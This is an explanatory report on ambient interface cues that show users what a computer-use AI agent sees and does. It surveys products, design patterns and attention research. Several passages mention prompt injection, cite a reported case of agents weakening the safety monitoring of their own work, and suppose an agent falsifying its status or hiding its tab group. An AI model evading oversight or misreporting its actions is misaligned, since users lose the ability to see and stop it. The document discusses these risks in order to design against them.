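# Ambient "shared vision" cues: showing people what an AI agent sees and does while it works

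## What shared vision cues are

A shared vision cue is an on-screen sign that an AI agent is working, that it can see a certain page or area, and that the person can step in. A typical example is a soft glow around the browser tab where the agent is operating. The glow stays visible while the agent works, and the person doesn't have to respond to it or dismiss it. Designers call such signs ambient because people can notice them while focusing on something else.

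The name "shared vision" comes from Shape of AI, Emily Campbell's library of interface patterns for AI products. *Trust builders* (Campbell, 2025) lists other patterns from the library, including watermarks on generated content and "footprints" that let users trace an AI's steps from prompt to result. The shared vision pattern covers a newer situation, in which software operates a website or desktop whether or not the user is watching.

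### How a computer-use agent works

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by repeatedly observing, choosing an action and carrying it out. A computer-use agent does this in ordinary websites and programs by clicking, typing and scrolling. Suppose a person is writing a report in one browser tab and has asked an agent to reorder dishwasher tablets, bin bags and coffee from an online shop in another. *Sidekick* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is built around a very similar scenario, in which a user writes a paper while an agent fills in a spreadsheet.

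A program first captures an image of the shop's page and sends it to the AI model along with the user's instruction. The model returns an action, such as a left click at the pixel position of the "Order again" button. The model has no direct connection to the browser, so the program performs the click, captures the changed page and sends back the new image. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Computer use tool*, calls this exchange the "agent loop". The loop needs no input from the user and ends when the model returns an answer without a further action, or when the program reaches a set limit on repetitions.

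OpenAI's *Computer use* describes the same cycle in five steps. Both companies also let the model return several actions at once, such as a click, a typed search term and a request for a new screenshot. Anthropic warns that such a batch can complete a multistep action within a single turn, and advises developers who want human approval to check before each action in it. Someone watching can see several changes in a row, with no natural pause in which to object.

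Screenshots are only one kind of input an agent can use. Kulikowski and More, in *Build agent-friendly websites*, name two others: the page's raw HTML and the accessibility tree, a structured summary of buttons, fields and their states that browsers produce for assistive technology. Modern agents combine all three. The agent's field of view, the part of the screen, page or data it can take in, may therefore differ from what the user sees in the window.

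An agent that works from screenshots also can't see what happens between them. In *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, Su, Shao and colleagues (2026) report an average delay of 6.51 seconds between observing and acting on tasks from OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks for testing agents. They also cite a finding that a pop-up arriving in that gap can lower task success by 47%. If the shop marks the coffee as sold out during those seconds, the agent's next click is based on an outdated page. Su and colleagues built a small add-on model that watches the screen continuously and cancels outdated actions, but almost all agents still work from screenshots.

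Little of this activity shows on the screen by itself. In *The Strategy and Patterns Shaping AI in Chrome*, Kursat interviewed Monica Gonzalez, who manages design for Google's desktop browser. She explained that the traditional cursor does not move when Chrome's agent acts, because the actions run at the level of the page's HTML. Without some added sign, a user who glanced at the shop's tab would see goods appear in the basket with no indication of who put them there.

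### The Shape of AI pattern

According to Shape of AI's *Shared vision*, as AI becomes more autonomous, people need these cues to monitor it without disrupting its flow and to intervene if necessary. The entry lists three goals for the cues: drawing the user's attention, showing what the AI sees, and signaling that the user is free to step in.

Comet, a browser from Perplexity, shows a slight inset glow on the page where its assistant is active. Operator, an agent that OpenAI released as a research preview in January 2025, displayed its browser in a window inside the chat, updated in real time, with a menu for taking over. The two products meet the three goals to different degrees. Comet's glow attracts attention and marks the page, but it doesn't show what on the page the assistant has taken in, and users need separate controls to intervene. Shape of AI says the cue is only a glow so far,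 and suggests that colour might one day tell users when to step in. Operator's window did more to meet the second and third goals, but only when the user had the chat open.

An earlier version of Shape of AI's *Human in the loop* entry ranked three measures by the risk of the agent's actions. Ambient cues were for the lowest risk, visible reasoning that a user can follow step by step came next, and points where the agent stops for review and approval were for the highest. The newer entry drops this scale, which is a loss because a designer who reads only that version could think that ambient cues, the lightest of the three measures, are enough on their own.

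The newer entry lists five design considerations, and its points about friction and security carry over from the earlier version:

- Friction should be warranted. An agent that keeps stopping will frustrate users who expected it to finish the job, so it could ask for the likely permissions at the start.
- Users should not confuse oversight with security. Prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly obeys text in a page or file as if it were an instruction, can succeed while the glow is on. The browser company Brave documented an attack of this kind on Comet's assistant, using a Reddit thread.
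- Users should be able to confine the agent to a particular tab, application or frame.
- Overlays, outlines or tooltips should mark those boundaries for as long as they apply.
- The agent's record of its work should include screenshots and specific details, so that users can audit what it saw as well as what it did.

The advice to gather permissions early is open to dispute, since OpenAI tells developers to do nearly the opposite. It wants the agent to make all the safe progress it can, then ask immediately before the risky step. Under its rules, a user's first instruction can approve logging in to the shop, but a payment always needs approval at the moment of purchase. An agent that follows these rules will therefore stop at least once during the household order, whatever the user agreed to at the outset. A shared vision cue is useful while the agent works unattended before that stop.

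Researchers tend to treat the parts of this pattern separately. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents*, Liang, Barik and colleagues (2025) reviewed eleven agents, interviewed eight practitioners and then observed 20 users with a mock agent that a researcher operated. Their taxonomy of 21 kinds of design consideration has separate entries for the visibility of the agent's activities, the communication of its status, the user's means of intervention and the scope of the agent's access. Liang and colleagues also distinguish users who actively follow an agent's progress from users who step away or work on something else in parallel. Ambient cues matter most for the second group, which includes the person writing the report, because someone already watching the shop's page has less need of a glow to show activity there.

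### Older ideas behind the pattern

The idea of informing people at the edge of attention is at least three decades old. Weiser and Brown (1995), of the research centre Xerox PARC, called for "calm technology" that would engage both the centre and the periphery of attention. They defined the periphery as what people are attuned to without explicitly attending to it. For example, a driver does not listen to the engine but notices an unusual noise. Their main example of calm technology was the Dangling String, by the artist Natalie Jeremijenko, an eight-foot piece of plastic that hung from a small ceiling motor and twitched with each bit of data that crossed the office network. The string twitched every few seconds when the network was quiet and whirled when it was busy, making a noise that people in nearby offices could hear without looking up.

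Weiser and Brown thought that a calm technology has to move easily between the periphery and the centre of attention, and that people gain control by bringing it to the centre. A glow that someone can notice but not act on supports only part of this movement. They also thought that on-screen displays of network traffic worked poorly in the periphery, because symbols require interpretation and attention. The same objection applies to any agent cue that is mostly text. However, their essay reports no experiment, and they described their own thinking as incomplete.

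The "shared" in shared vision comes from a different tradition, research on groupware. Gutwin and Greenberg (2001), in *A Descriptive Framework of Workspace Awareness for Real-Time Groupware*, studied software in which several people work on the same whiteboard or layout from different places. They defined "workspace awareness" as a person's moment-by-moment understanding of what someone else is doing in the shared space. Face to face, this awareness takes almost no effort. When an aircraft's captain reaches across the cockpit to lower the landing gear, the first officer sees the movement and knows that the job is done. This is called consequential communication, information that people's activity conveys without their intending it. Groupware loses most of this information because it shows hands and bodies only as small pointers, so designers have to put some of it back.

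Gutwin and Greenberg divided awareness into elements, each tied to a simple question. Presence concerns whether anyone is in the workspace, and action concerns what they are doing. View is the area a collaborator can see, and reach is the area they can change, which sometimes extends beyond their view. This distinction fits agents well, since the shopping agent may be able to change the delivery address saved elsewhere in the account while it has only a product page in view. However, the framework describes groups of two to five people, so applying it to software is an analogy. People know roughly what a colleague takes in by looking at a page, but few users could guess what an agent takes in from the page's HTML.

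### A working definition

Goals and examples leave open what counts as a shared vision cue. Four conditions settle most cases:

1. The cue is passive. The person does not have to respond, and the agent carries on in the meantime.
2. It is persistent. It remains visible throughout the agent's work, in a place where the person is likely to see it.
3. It follows the agent's current state, and so changes when the agent starts, stops, gets stuck or moves elsewhere.
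4. It leads to a way of stepping in, through a control beside it or an obvious click away.

A confirmation is a request for approval that stops the agent until the user answers, so it does not meet the first condition. For example, when the agent reaches the shop's payment page, it asks whether to buy and waits for the user to reply.

Notifications can be passive, but each one appears once and then disappears. Chang and colleagues ran a preliminary study with 15 users of generative AI tools and three experts on computer-use agents. Participants relied on notifications to learn that a task had finished, and those who came back after a long wait often had to scroll through logs or chat histories to work out what had happened.

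A work log, the running text list of an agent's steps that researchers also call a trace, is harder to classify. While the agent is running, a visible log beside a stop button can meet all four conditions. Once the run is over, a reader can still find in the log that the agent ordered the wrong coffee, but it is too late to prevent it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested people on this after-the-run case, using an interface that kept an agent's screenshots and text but removed the live browser and any connection to a working agent.

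Loading spinners are passive and persistent, but they look the same whether the agent is comparing prices or has opened the wrong account, and they usually have no control attached. According to Shape of AI, spinners are acceptable where errors do little harm, such as when a form times out, but insufficient once an AI acts on a user's behalf. In the interview with Kursat, Gonzalez described the glows and animations of current AI products as the spinner's successor. By these conditions, an animation that looks the same in every state and has no control nearby is still a spinner.

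A live view, a window that shows the agent's browser or screen as it acts, is one borderline case. It contains a lot of information, but it works as a cue only while people can see it. When it is hidden behind another window, a separate cue can direct people to it.

A tab icon that shows the agent's state but has no stop button meets the first three conditions. It also meets the fourth if clicking it opens the shop's tab and a stop button is in plain sight there. If the person has to search through menus for the stop button, the icon only shows status and doesn't meet the fourth condition.

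A glow that stays on while the agent is idle fails the third condition, and it may be worse than no glow because users can learn to ignore it or find it reassuring. An experiment by Chang and colleagues gives some direct evidence about unchanging signs. Thirty participants did arithmetic while an agent filled in a spreadsheet and deliberately introduced errors. One version had a small, always-visible window with text summaries and a fixed colour. The researchers suspected that the fixed colour created a false sense of security, and one participant said it "made it seem everything was fine". The full Sidekick system's window turned from green to yellow, orange and red as consecutive errors mounted. Participants using it ended with an average of 1.31 spreadsheet errors, compared with 2.32 for the fixed-colour version. Sidekick also added screenshots, speech and replays, so the difference can't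 be attributed to the changing colour alone.

### Two senses of "without interrupting"

Descriptions of ambient cues often promise monitoring without interruption, which can mean not interrupting the agent or not interrupting the person. Shape of AI uses the first meaning when it describes monitoring AI without disrupting its flow, and the second when the same entry praises the signals in semi-automated cars for not distracting drivers. A design can avoid one kind of interruption while causing the other, as four ways of handling the household order show.

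| Design | Does the agent keep working? | Does the person keep writing? |
|---|---|---|
| A steady glow on the shop's tab | Yes | Yes |
| A spoken commentary on every click | Yes | With difficulty |
| A silent pause until the user approves the payment | No | Yes |
| A pop-up over the report that asks for approval | No | No |

When an agent pauses silently, the failure is easy to overlook because the pause disturbs nobody. Shape of AI describes a user who comes back expecting a finished task and finds it halted midway.

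Sidekick's coloured window normally interrupts neither the user nor the agent, but the system pauses the agent after more than eight consecutive errors. It also keeps the agent paused while a returning user watches a replay, which delays the agent but saves the user from having to catch up while the work continues. The richer signals did not measurably harm participants' performance on their own task, since arithmetic scores did not differ significantly between the three versions of the interface that Chang and colleagues compared. However, one participant complained of split attention and preferred the plain chat.

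Unlike the silent pause, Operator's watch mode let the agent keep working, but only while the user watched. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) explains that the agent required the user's active supervision on particularly sensitive websites, such as email. A user with a report to write had to put off either the report or the agent's task.

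## How current products show an agent at work

Operator, with its live window and watch mode, no longer exists. OpenAI folded it into ChatGPT agent and closed Operator's website, then withdrew ChatGPT agent too. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* page now refers people to ChatGPT Work, its current agent for long tasks.

Two other products closed in 2026. On 13 May, Microsoft retired Copilot Mode, an optional AI setting in its Edge browser, and moved the features into Edge itself. According to a footnote in Microsoft's *New updates to Edge across desktop and mobile* (2026), the part that operated websites became Browse with Copilot, for Microsoft 365 Premium subscribers in the United States. OpenAI closed its own browser, Atlas, on 9 August, the date announced in its *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* and confirmed in Engadget's *ChatGPT can now look at your Chrome tabs to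 do tasks* (2026).

This turnover matters because people have to learn what a cue means. Someone who started with Operator in January 2025 has since had to learn two more OpenAI interfaces for the same kind of task.

### Agents that work in the user's own tabs

Gemini in Chrome, Browse with Copilot, Claude in Chrome, OpenAI's Chrome extension and Perplexity's Comet all let an agent work in the user's own browser. The agent's tabs appear beside the user's, so people need a way to tell them apart. Google and Microsoft put an icon on the agent's tab, while Anthropic and OpenAI put the agent's tabs in a group.

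In Chrome, the user would start the household order by typing a request to Gemini, which replies with a plan. The user checks the plan and clicks "Start Task", and an icon appears on the shop's tab. If Gemini needs help, an alert appears at the top of the browser, where someone writing a report in another tab can see it. To step in, the user can click "Take over task" on the shop's tab, click "Stop" in the Gemini panel, or close the tab. Afterwards, an icon in the browser history marks the sites that Gemini visited. Google's help page *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* covers all these steps but doesn't explain the glow that Chrome also displays.

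The agent waits for the user to approve the plan, so the plan is a confirmation rather than a shared vision cue. It still makes later monitoring easier, since the user knows roughly what to expect on the shop's tab. However, Gemini chooses the sites itself, so a user who approved a coffee order may find the agent placing it at an unfamiliar shop.

Google calls monitoring "the most important way to protect against risk" with this feature, and it lets Ultra subscribers make up to 200 requests a day. Yet in *The new era of browsing*, Google's launch announcement, Tabriz promoted the side panel as a way to keep one's main work open in one tab while handling a different task. Microsoft also advises people to watch Copilot closely, and Anthropic tells users that they can focus on other work while Claude runs in the background. Users can't fully watch an agent and do other work at the same time,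 so they have to rely largely on a small tab icon to keep track of it.

Edge puts a cursor icon on the tab where Copilot is working. Copilot can work in the current tab or open a new one, and the user can watch each step there and take control at any time. According to Microsoft's *Browse with Copilot*, the software takes screenshots of the pages Copilot visits and keeps them with the conversation for up to 30 days, so users can check later what Copilot saw. It stops taking screenshots when the user takes control.

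The cursor icon shows only where Copilot acts. Copilot can also access the other tabs open in the same window, but Microsoft mentions no icon for those. In *Meet Copilot Mode in Edge* (2025), Microsoft promised "clear visual cues" for when Copilot is taking an action, listening or viewing, and it repeated the promise in May 2026. Separate cues for acting and viewing would close this gap, but neither announcement describes what the cues look like.

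Claude in Chrome is a browser extension that puts the tabs Claude opens into a separate group with its own colour, so that users can tell them from their personal browsing. According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome*, users can also drag tabs into the group to let Claude view and act on all of them at once. The colour therefore marks where Claude works and much of what it can see, though the extension's side panel also reads whatever tab the user is on.

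By default, Claude no longer asks for approval before every action. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes a separate classifier that automatically checks each action against the user's request and blocks any that don't match. Claude still pauses for some decisions, and it can send a notification or play a sound when it needs the user. With fewer approvals, users depend more on the tab group and side panel to know what Claude is doing.

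Those cues also appear on only one screen, but the agent's sessions can now move between devices. According to Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*, a task started in the browser can continue in the desktop, web and phone apps. A task started on a phone can also run in Chrome on a connected computer, according to Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork*. The user can't see that computer's coloured tabs from the phone.

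OpenAI's extension began as a tool for Codex, the company's coding agent. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* describes tab groups that keep each conversation's work together. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex for Chrome*, gives the example of three simultaneous conversations, which produce three groups that the user can collapse separately. Unlike a single icon, the groups show a user with three agents which task each tab belongs to. OpenAI's store listing, *Codex*, presented the groups as a way for the agent to work without taking over the user's browsing. The agent also left useful pages open for review when it finished.

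The audience for these groups has grown well beyond programmers. Since October 2026, ChatGPT has been able to use the extension to fill in forms and send messages. Digital Matters' *The ChatGPT Chrome Extension Now Acts on Your Tabs* (2026) reported that the store listing showed seven million users that month.

Comet combines its glow with more detailed text. The AI Agent Index, an online catalogue of agents hosted by MIT, records that users can see the assistant's reasoning and a trace of its actions, and can pause or stop it at any time. The Technology Express' *Perplexity Upgrades Comet Assistant With Stronger AI Safeguards* reports that the step-by-step reasoning appears in a side panel called the sidecar.

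### Why Chrome uses a glow instead of a moving cursor

Chrome's designers first considered a cursor that would move across the page as the agent worked. Gonzalez told Kursat that they realised the cursor "added complexity without precision". They chose a subtle glow on the window and the tab strip instead.

Using a glow instead of an animated pointer makes sense because Chrome's agent works without a pointer. The designers would have had to invent the pointer's movement, and users might have thought it showed the agent's exact position. The glow shows only that an agent is active in the window.

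An agent that works from screenshots, however, chooses a pixel position for each click, so a marker at that position would be accurate. Claude's extension, for instance, requests the size of the user's screen so that it can click in the right places. Unlike a glow, a drawn cursor could show which button such an agent had just pressed.

Chrome uses labels as well as the glow. Gemini can respond to a request with a written answer or a series of clicks, and Gonzalez worried about how users would know that a task was about to start. Her team added visible labels to announce the task and what it will do, an idea they called the "voice of the agent". People switch tabs constantly, so the labels had to make sense at a glance to someone who came across a running task. The team also used colour, with green meaning good.

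Gonzalez also thinks that showing too much technical detail can make a product harder to use. These are an experienced designer's judgements. She mentions early explorations of the cursor but gives no results from them, so the interview explains Google's choice but doesn't show that users notice or understand the glow better.

### Agents with a browser of their own

When an agent has its own browser, users won't mistake its tabs for their own, but they may not see its work at all. OpenAI's cloud browser runs on a remote computer and keeps working after the user leaves the conversation or shuts down their machine. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, users follow its progress in the conversation, and it pauses when it needs information, a login or a confirmation. The progress report is a useful cue only while the conversation is open, and Operator's window has the same weakness.

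Taking over can also fail. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* describes a reviewer's test the day after the feature launched. The cloud browser sometimes prompted the reviewer to take over, but the interface had frozen or the login panel didn't appear. On an iPhone, the reviewer was able to take over and pass a CAPTCHA, a test that websites use to block automated visitors, and the agent then finished its work. This is one person's experience of a new feature.

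OpenAI and Anthropic also offer browsers inside their desktop apps, where the page is easier to follow. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes a browser in which the user and ChatGPT see the same page. The user can also direct ChatGPT's attention by selecting part of the page and attaching a comment for ChatGPT to address. Claude's built-in browser opens in a panel beside the task, so the user can watch without switching windows.

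Users of one company's agent can see different cues depending on which tool it uses. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* explains how to choose between desktop programs, the built-in browser and Chrome by typing "@" in a chat. ChatGPT decides when to use the cloud browser, and it may use a connected app without a browser. The same coffee order could appear as a group of tabs, a page in the ChatGPT app or a few lines of text.

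Developers who build their own agents face this problem from the start. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, provides them with headless browsers, which run without a visible window. Cloudflare's *Browser Run* (2026) introduced three tools for seeing inside:

- Live View shows in real time what the agent sees and does.
- Human in the Loop lets an agent that is stuck, for example at a login page, hand over to a person, who later hands back control.
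- Session recordings preserve page changes, user interactions and navigation, so developers can investigate what went wrong.

Cloudflare also raised its limit on concurrent browsers from 30 to 120. Nobody can watch 120 live views at once, so a developer running that many agents needs a smaller cue that shows which view to open.

The table compares the main products as they stood in late 2026.

| Product | What signals activity | What marks the field of view | What shows actions | How to stop or take over |
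|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini in Chrome | Tab icon; glow on window and tab strip | Icon on the working tab | The page itself; marked sites in the history | "Take over task", "Stop" or closing the tab |
| Browse with Copilot in Edge | Cursor icon on the tab | Icon on the working tab; saved screenshots | The page itself, step by step | Take control at any time |
| Claude in Chrome | Coloured tab group; side panel | Tab group, plus the tab the user is on | The page itself; side panel | Stop the task; Claude also pauses for some approvals |
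| ChatGPT extension for Chrome | Tab group for each task | Tab group in part, since ChatGPT can read other open tabs | The page itself; chat | ChatGPT asks the user to take over when needed |
| ChatGPT cloud browser | Progress in the conversation | Website addresses and screenshots | Progress in the conversation | Link to take over |
| Comet | Glow on the page | Glow, for the page as a whole | Reasoning and actions in the side panel | Pause or stop at any time |
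| Cloudflare Browser Run | Live View | Live View | Live View; session recordings | Human in the Loop |

Every product gives some sign that the agent is active, but they show what the agent can see much less precisely. Most mark a tab or a page, and none of the makers describes a way to mark the part of a page that the agent has actually processed.

### Who draws the cue

In a browser window, the website controls the page area, and the browser controls the frame around it, including the tab strip and the address bar. A website can draw almost anything in the page area, including a glow, a moving cursor or a "Take over task" button. A dishonest shop could copy an agent's banner to suggest that the agent had paused when it was still working. It could also imitate the agent's request for help and ask the user to type in a card number.

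A browser extension can show its cue inside the web page or outside it. MyAgentPlatform, an extension that lets an agent act in the user's Chrome browser, displays a banner on any page the agent is controlling. The banner is hard to miss, but because it is inside the page, the website's code could imitate it and might be able to cover or remove it. The extension's pause and stop controls are safer because they are in a popup outside the page.

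Vaughan notes that the extension decides which tabs belong in a tab group, but Chrome draws and colours the group. A website cannot join a group or change its colour. Another extension might be able to, if the user has given it permission to manage tab groups.

Chrome and Edge can draw their own agents' cues in the browser frame, but websites can imitate some of these cues more easily than others. Each site supplies the icon and title on its tab, so it could choose an icon that resembles Edge's cursor. A glow along the whole tab strip is harder to fake because websites can't draw there. This is another advantage of Chrome's design, though Gonzalez didn't give it as a reason.

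An agent that operates desktop programs works outside the browser, so the agent's app or the operating system has to provide the cue. On a Mac, OpenAI's tool for controlling desktop apps needs the Screen Recording and Accessibility permissions. The operating system is well placed to show a reliable cue because it grants those permissions and ordinary programs can't use them without it.

A website shown in a live view can display a false message or button, just as it could in an ordinary tab. Controls for stopping the agent therefore belong in the surrounding app, clearly separated from the live view. To guard against the related risk of phishing, OpenAI's cloud browser uses a second AI model to check a sign-in request, and where the user's details will go, before the user sees the request.

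### Keeping the cue independent of the agent

A cue that no website can copy is still unreliable if the agent itself produces it. Suppose the shopping agent writes its own status line, and hidden text on the shop's page tricks it into changing the delivery address. The agent might keep reporting that it is comparing coffee prices. The program that carries out the agent's clicks is a more reliable source, because it handles the address change whether or not the agent mentions it. For the same reason, a glow should come on when that program receives an action, not when the agent reports that it is working.

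In October 2026, ABC News reported OpenAI's disclosure that some of its agents had weakened the safety monitoring of their own work. An agent that could alter its own glow or tab group might similarly hide its activity from the user. Tab groups need particular care because Engadget lists organising tabs among ChatGPT's tasks in Chrome. Unless the extension prevents it, the agent could move its own tab out of the group that identifies it.

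Users also need a way to step in that doesn't depend on the agent. One way to take over OpenAI's cloud browser is to ask ChatGPT, which replies with a link. This is convenient, but the agent may not send the link when it is malfunctioning, which is when a user is most likely to want control. In Chrome, a user can stop Gemini by closing the task tab, which doesn't require a reply from the agent.

Anthropic's classifier applies a similar separation to the agent's actions. The company tested Claude Opus 5 with attacks from professional red-teamers, who try to break a system to find its weaknesses. Prompt injections that reached the model succeeded 3.8% of the time without extra safeguards. None succeeded once Anthropic added the classifier and a set of probes that scan web content for attacks. These checks make the agent less likely to go wrong, but they don't give the user a continuous view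 of its work.

Independent software can still be wrong. On 30 November 2026, *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse* (Chen, 2026) reported a dispute over whether Comet's setting for access to browsing history works. If it doesn't work as labelled, the browser itself has misinformed users about what the assistant can read.

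## Being noticed without interrupting

Even a cue that neither a website nor the agent can falsify is useless if the user never notices it. Shape of AI's first goal for shared vision cues is to attract attention. But an ambient cue also has to let people concentrate on other work, such as writing a report, and making it easier to ignore also makes it easier to miss.

How much a missed cue matters depends on what it would have shown. Pousman and Stasko's *A Taxonomy of Ambient Information Systems* describes ambient systems as displaying information that is important but not critical. An agent's comparison of coffee prices fits that description, so a glow is suitable. The same glow is too weak when the agent is about to pay for forty bags of coffee, because the user could miss something critical.

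### Five notification levels

Tara Matthews and colleagues built a software toolkit for displays at the edge of attention. Designers use it to give each piece of incoming information one of five notification levels, which determine how strongly the display draws attention to it. According to a summary of the toolkit in the EQUIS Lab Wiki, more important information should take up more of a person's attention. The table applies the five levels to the household order.

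| Level | What the display does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | Nothing changes | The agent scrolls past a product |
| Change blind | Changes too subtly to catch the eye, but shows the new state at the next glance | A soft glow fades in on the shop's page; a small icon appears on its tab |
| Make aware | Catches the eye but lets the person carry on | The glow turns from green to amber because the coffee has sold out |
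| Interrupt | Draws attention away from the person's task | A sound plays because the shop wants a login |
| Demand attention | Stays until the person dismisses or answers it | A pop-up over the report requests approval for the payment |

These placements are approximate because a cue's level also depends on how it changes. A glow that flashes on is harder to miss than one that fades in over several seconds. A slow shift from green to amber might belong with the change-blind cues, even though the designer meant amber as a warning.

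Pousman and Stasko put the "change blind" and "make aware" levels at the core of ambient design. They place alarms and dialog windows further from that core, though they found the idea of moving smoothly from subtle to jarring signals interesting. They also replaced the "ignore" level with "user poll", for displays that people have to call up themselves. The progress report of OpenAI's cloud browser is one such display.

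Pousman and Stasko classified 19 systems on this scale by the level of alert that the designers intended, whether or not anyone had tested it on users. A cue can therefore be classified as "make aware" even if most people overlook it.

### Why people miss quiet cues

Inattentional blindness is the failure to see something in plain view because one's attention is on something else. Someone searching for the right word in a report can look towards the tab strip and miss a new icon there.

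Change blindness is the failure to notice that something has changed, especially when the change is gradual or happens while a person is looking elsewhere. The writer may know that the shop's tab has a glow but not realise that it is now amber, because noticing the change requires comparing the present colour with a remembered one.

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a signal that keeps recurring without consequence. A user whose last thirty orders went smoothly has little reason to look at the glow during the next one.

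Larger and more abrupt signals help against both kinds of blindness, but people are more likely to get used to them if they appear often.

The light beside a laptop's webcam resembles an agent's glow because it is passive and stays on while the camera records. In *Somebody's Watching Me?*, Portnoff, Lee and colleagues tested whether people notice it. In 2014, they recruited 98 people for what they described as a study of how people perform tasks on a laptop. Each participant spent 10 to 15 minutes reading a passage, writing an essay, playing a game or watching a talk. At a random moment, the webcam and its blue light came on for ten seconds. They did so again while the participant took a short paper test in front of the laptop.

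When the researchers then asked whether anything unexpected had happened, 27.6% reported the light or the camera for the computer task, and nobody did for the paper test. When given a list of possible events, 44.9% said they had noticed the light during the computer task and 5.1% during the paper test. The type of computer task made no significant difference, so the essay writers, who most resemble the person writing the report, were not clearly more or less likely to notice the light.

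The webcam recordings support these answers. Of the 94 people who let the researchers use their videos, 46 looked at the camera during the computer task. All 46 first looked within four seconds of the light coming on, 33 of them immediately, and nobody looked for the first time in the remaining six seconds. This suggests that a light attracts attention mainly when it appears. Leaving a glow on for ten minutes may attract little more attention, although it gives the user something to check. A ten-second test is too short to settle this.

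Portnoff and colleagues then tried a much bolder signal on 81 new participants, who all watched the talk. For about half of them, a translucent red camera symbol filled the screen, blinked three times, then shrank into the top right corner and blinked for another seven seconds. The table combines the results of both experiments, using participants' answers to the list of events.

| Indicator | Noticed it at the computer | Noticed it during the paper test | Said the camera was recording (computer task) |
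|---|---|---|---|
| Blue light, first experiment (98 people) | 44.9% | 5.1% | 33.7% |
| Blue light, second experiment (37 people) | 40.5% | 5.4% | 37.8% |
| Blue light and red symbol (44 people) | 93.2% | 59.1% | 25.0% |

The red symbol solved most of the noticing problem, but it was no longer ambient, because a symbol that fills the screen and blinks would count as an interruption on the scale above. It also did not measurably improve understanding. Several people remembered red arrows or shapes but had no idea they stood for a camera, and the small drop in the share who reported a recording was not statistically significant.

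The symbol was larger than the light, was a different colour and moved, so the experiment can't show which of these features made the difference. Blinking alone may not be enough. In a pilot test, a webcam light that blinked once every two seconds was not significantly more noticeable than a steady one.

Phones have a more recent version of the same cue, a coloured dot at the top of the screen that appears when an app uses the camera or microphone. Guerra, Scalabrino and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Privacy Indicators*, gave 122 Android users four short tasks in imitations of popular apps, such as sending a photo on WhatsApp or playing a song on Spotify. The dot was visible in some versions and hidden in others. In two of the tasks, the app used the camera or microphone without needing it. The visible dot did not make people significantly better at telling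 when an app was using the camera or microphone. A larger and more informative indicator, tested on 38 people, did improve awareness significantly.

These studies tested signals that people had no reason to expect. Agent users know they have started an agent, so they are more likely to look for a sign of it, and a glow around a whole window is larger than a dot. But an agent may work for many minutes before anything needs the user's attention. The studies give good reason not to rely on a small tab icon as an alert, but their percentages don't apply to agents.

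### When the warning is a missing cue

Sometimes the sign of trouble is a missing cue. If the agent moves from the shop's tab to working in the user's email, but the program fails to draw a glow there, the user has to notice that the glow is missing.

In *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007) found that people usually log in even when security cues are missing. They had 67 customers of one bank carry out online banking tasks and removed a cue at each of two successive logins. At the first, they removed the browser's lock icon and the "https" in the address bar, and all 63 participants with usable results still entered their passwords. At the second, they removed a picture that each customer had chosen earlier and that the bank told customers to check before every login. They replaced it with an upgrade notice that had a misspelled heading, and 58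 of 60 people logged in.

Finally, a full-page browser warning, which was impossible to overlook, advised people not to continue to the site, but 30 of 57 still entered their passwords. The 22 people using their own accounts were more careful than those playing a role, but 8 of them also ignored the warning. One participant said he ignored it because he could see the correct picture. Someone who trusts a familiar green glow could similarly ignore an explicit warning when their agent is doing something wrong.

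An agent should signal danger by making something appear, since few people react when something vanishes. Above a certain level of risk, the agent has to stop until the user decides, because people can see even a more visible warning and continue.

The evidence on habituation is less clear. *Studying the Effectiveness of Security Images*, a later experiment on the same kind of bank picture, found that the form of habituation it tested made no difference. In the webcam experiments, people whose own webcams had once switched on unexpectedly noticed the indicator less often than others (20.8% against 56.6%). Portnoff and colleagues suspected another cause, such as the habit of covering the lens. Neither study followed people through weeks of ordinary use, which would be needed to learn whether users stop noticing an agent's glow.

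### What interruptions cost

Making every cue loud would help people miss fewer of them, but it would also disrupt their work. *Attention and Intention Goals Can Mediate Disruption* (2011) describes a "Disruption Manager", a program that regulated the interruptions people received during a complicated order-taking job. Performance rose by 26% on important tasks and by 32.5% on urgent ones, and users were five times as likely to respond effectively to instant messages. These figures measure the benefit of managing interruptions better, so they measure the harm of a single interruption only indirectly. But they suggest that people deal better with the messages that matter when software holds back or softens the rest.

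A quiet cue can also interrupt. In *Clipping Lists and Change Borders*, Matthews, Czerwinski and colleagues (2006) studied a situation much like having an agent working in another tab. They gave 26 people two high-priority jobs, a quiz and a series of file uploads, which repeatedly made them wait. During the waits, people worked on a picture puzzle and monitored shrunken windows at the sides of the screen. They also received emails, some necessary for the jobs and about a dozen irrelevant.

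The researchers compared two ways of improving the shrunken windows. One was a coloured border that was red while a window's content was changing and green when the change was complete. The other was a "clipping", a readable piece of the window, such as its progress bar or the latest email. With clippings, people completed their tasks in an average of 616 seconds, about 5% less than the 650 seconds they took without them. The borders did not make people significantly faster.

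Borders also made people more likely to leave their work for an irrelevant email when a border signalled it, although this comparison excludes 11 participants because of logging errors. Clippings made this less likely, because people could see who had written without opening the inbox. As one participant pointed out, most of the emails were irrelevant, so checking at every colour change did more harm than good.

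Even so, people liked the borders. Of the 25 who stated a preference, 21 chose an interface with them, and 17 of those 21 wanted both borders and clippings. User satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that a glow helps people work.

The result also qualifies Weiser and Brown's objection that text works poorly at the edge of attention. Reading a clipping takes more effort than seeing a colour, but it can save people from switching windows needlessly. For the household order, a green border that appears whenever the shop's page changes would prompt the writer to check the page dozens of times. Adding the words "Coffee sold out" next to the border would let the writer judge whether to look. However, the researchers had picked the most useful clippings in advance, while an agent's software would have to choose them automatically.

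Screen edges have been tested on phones too, in a study closer to the glow itself. <br>

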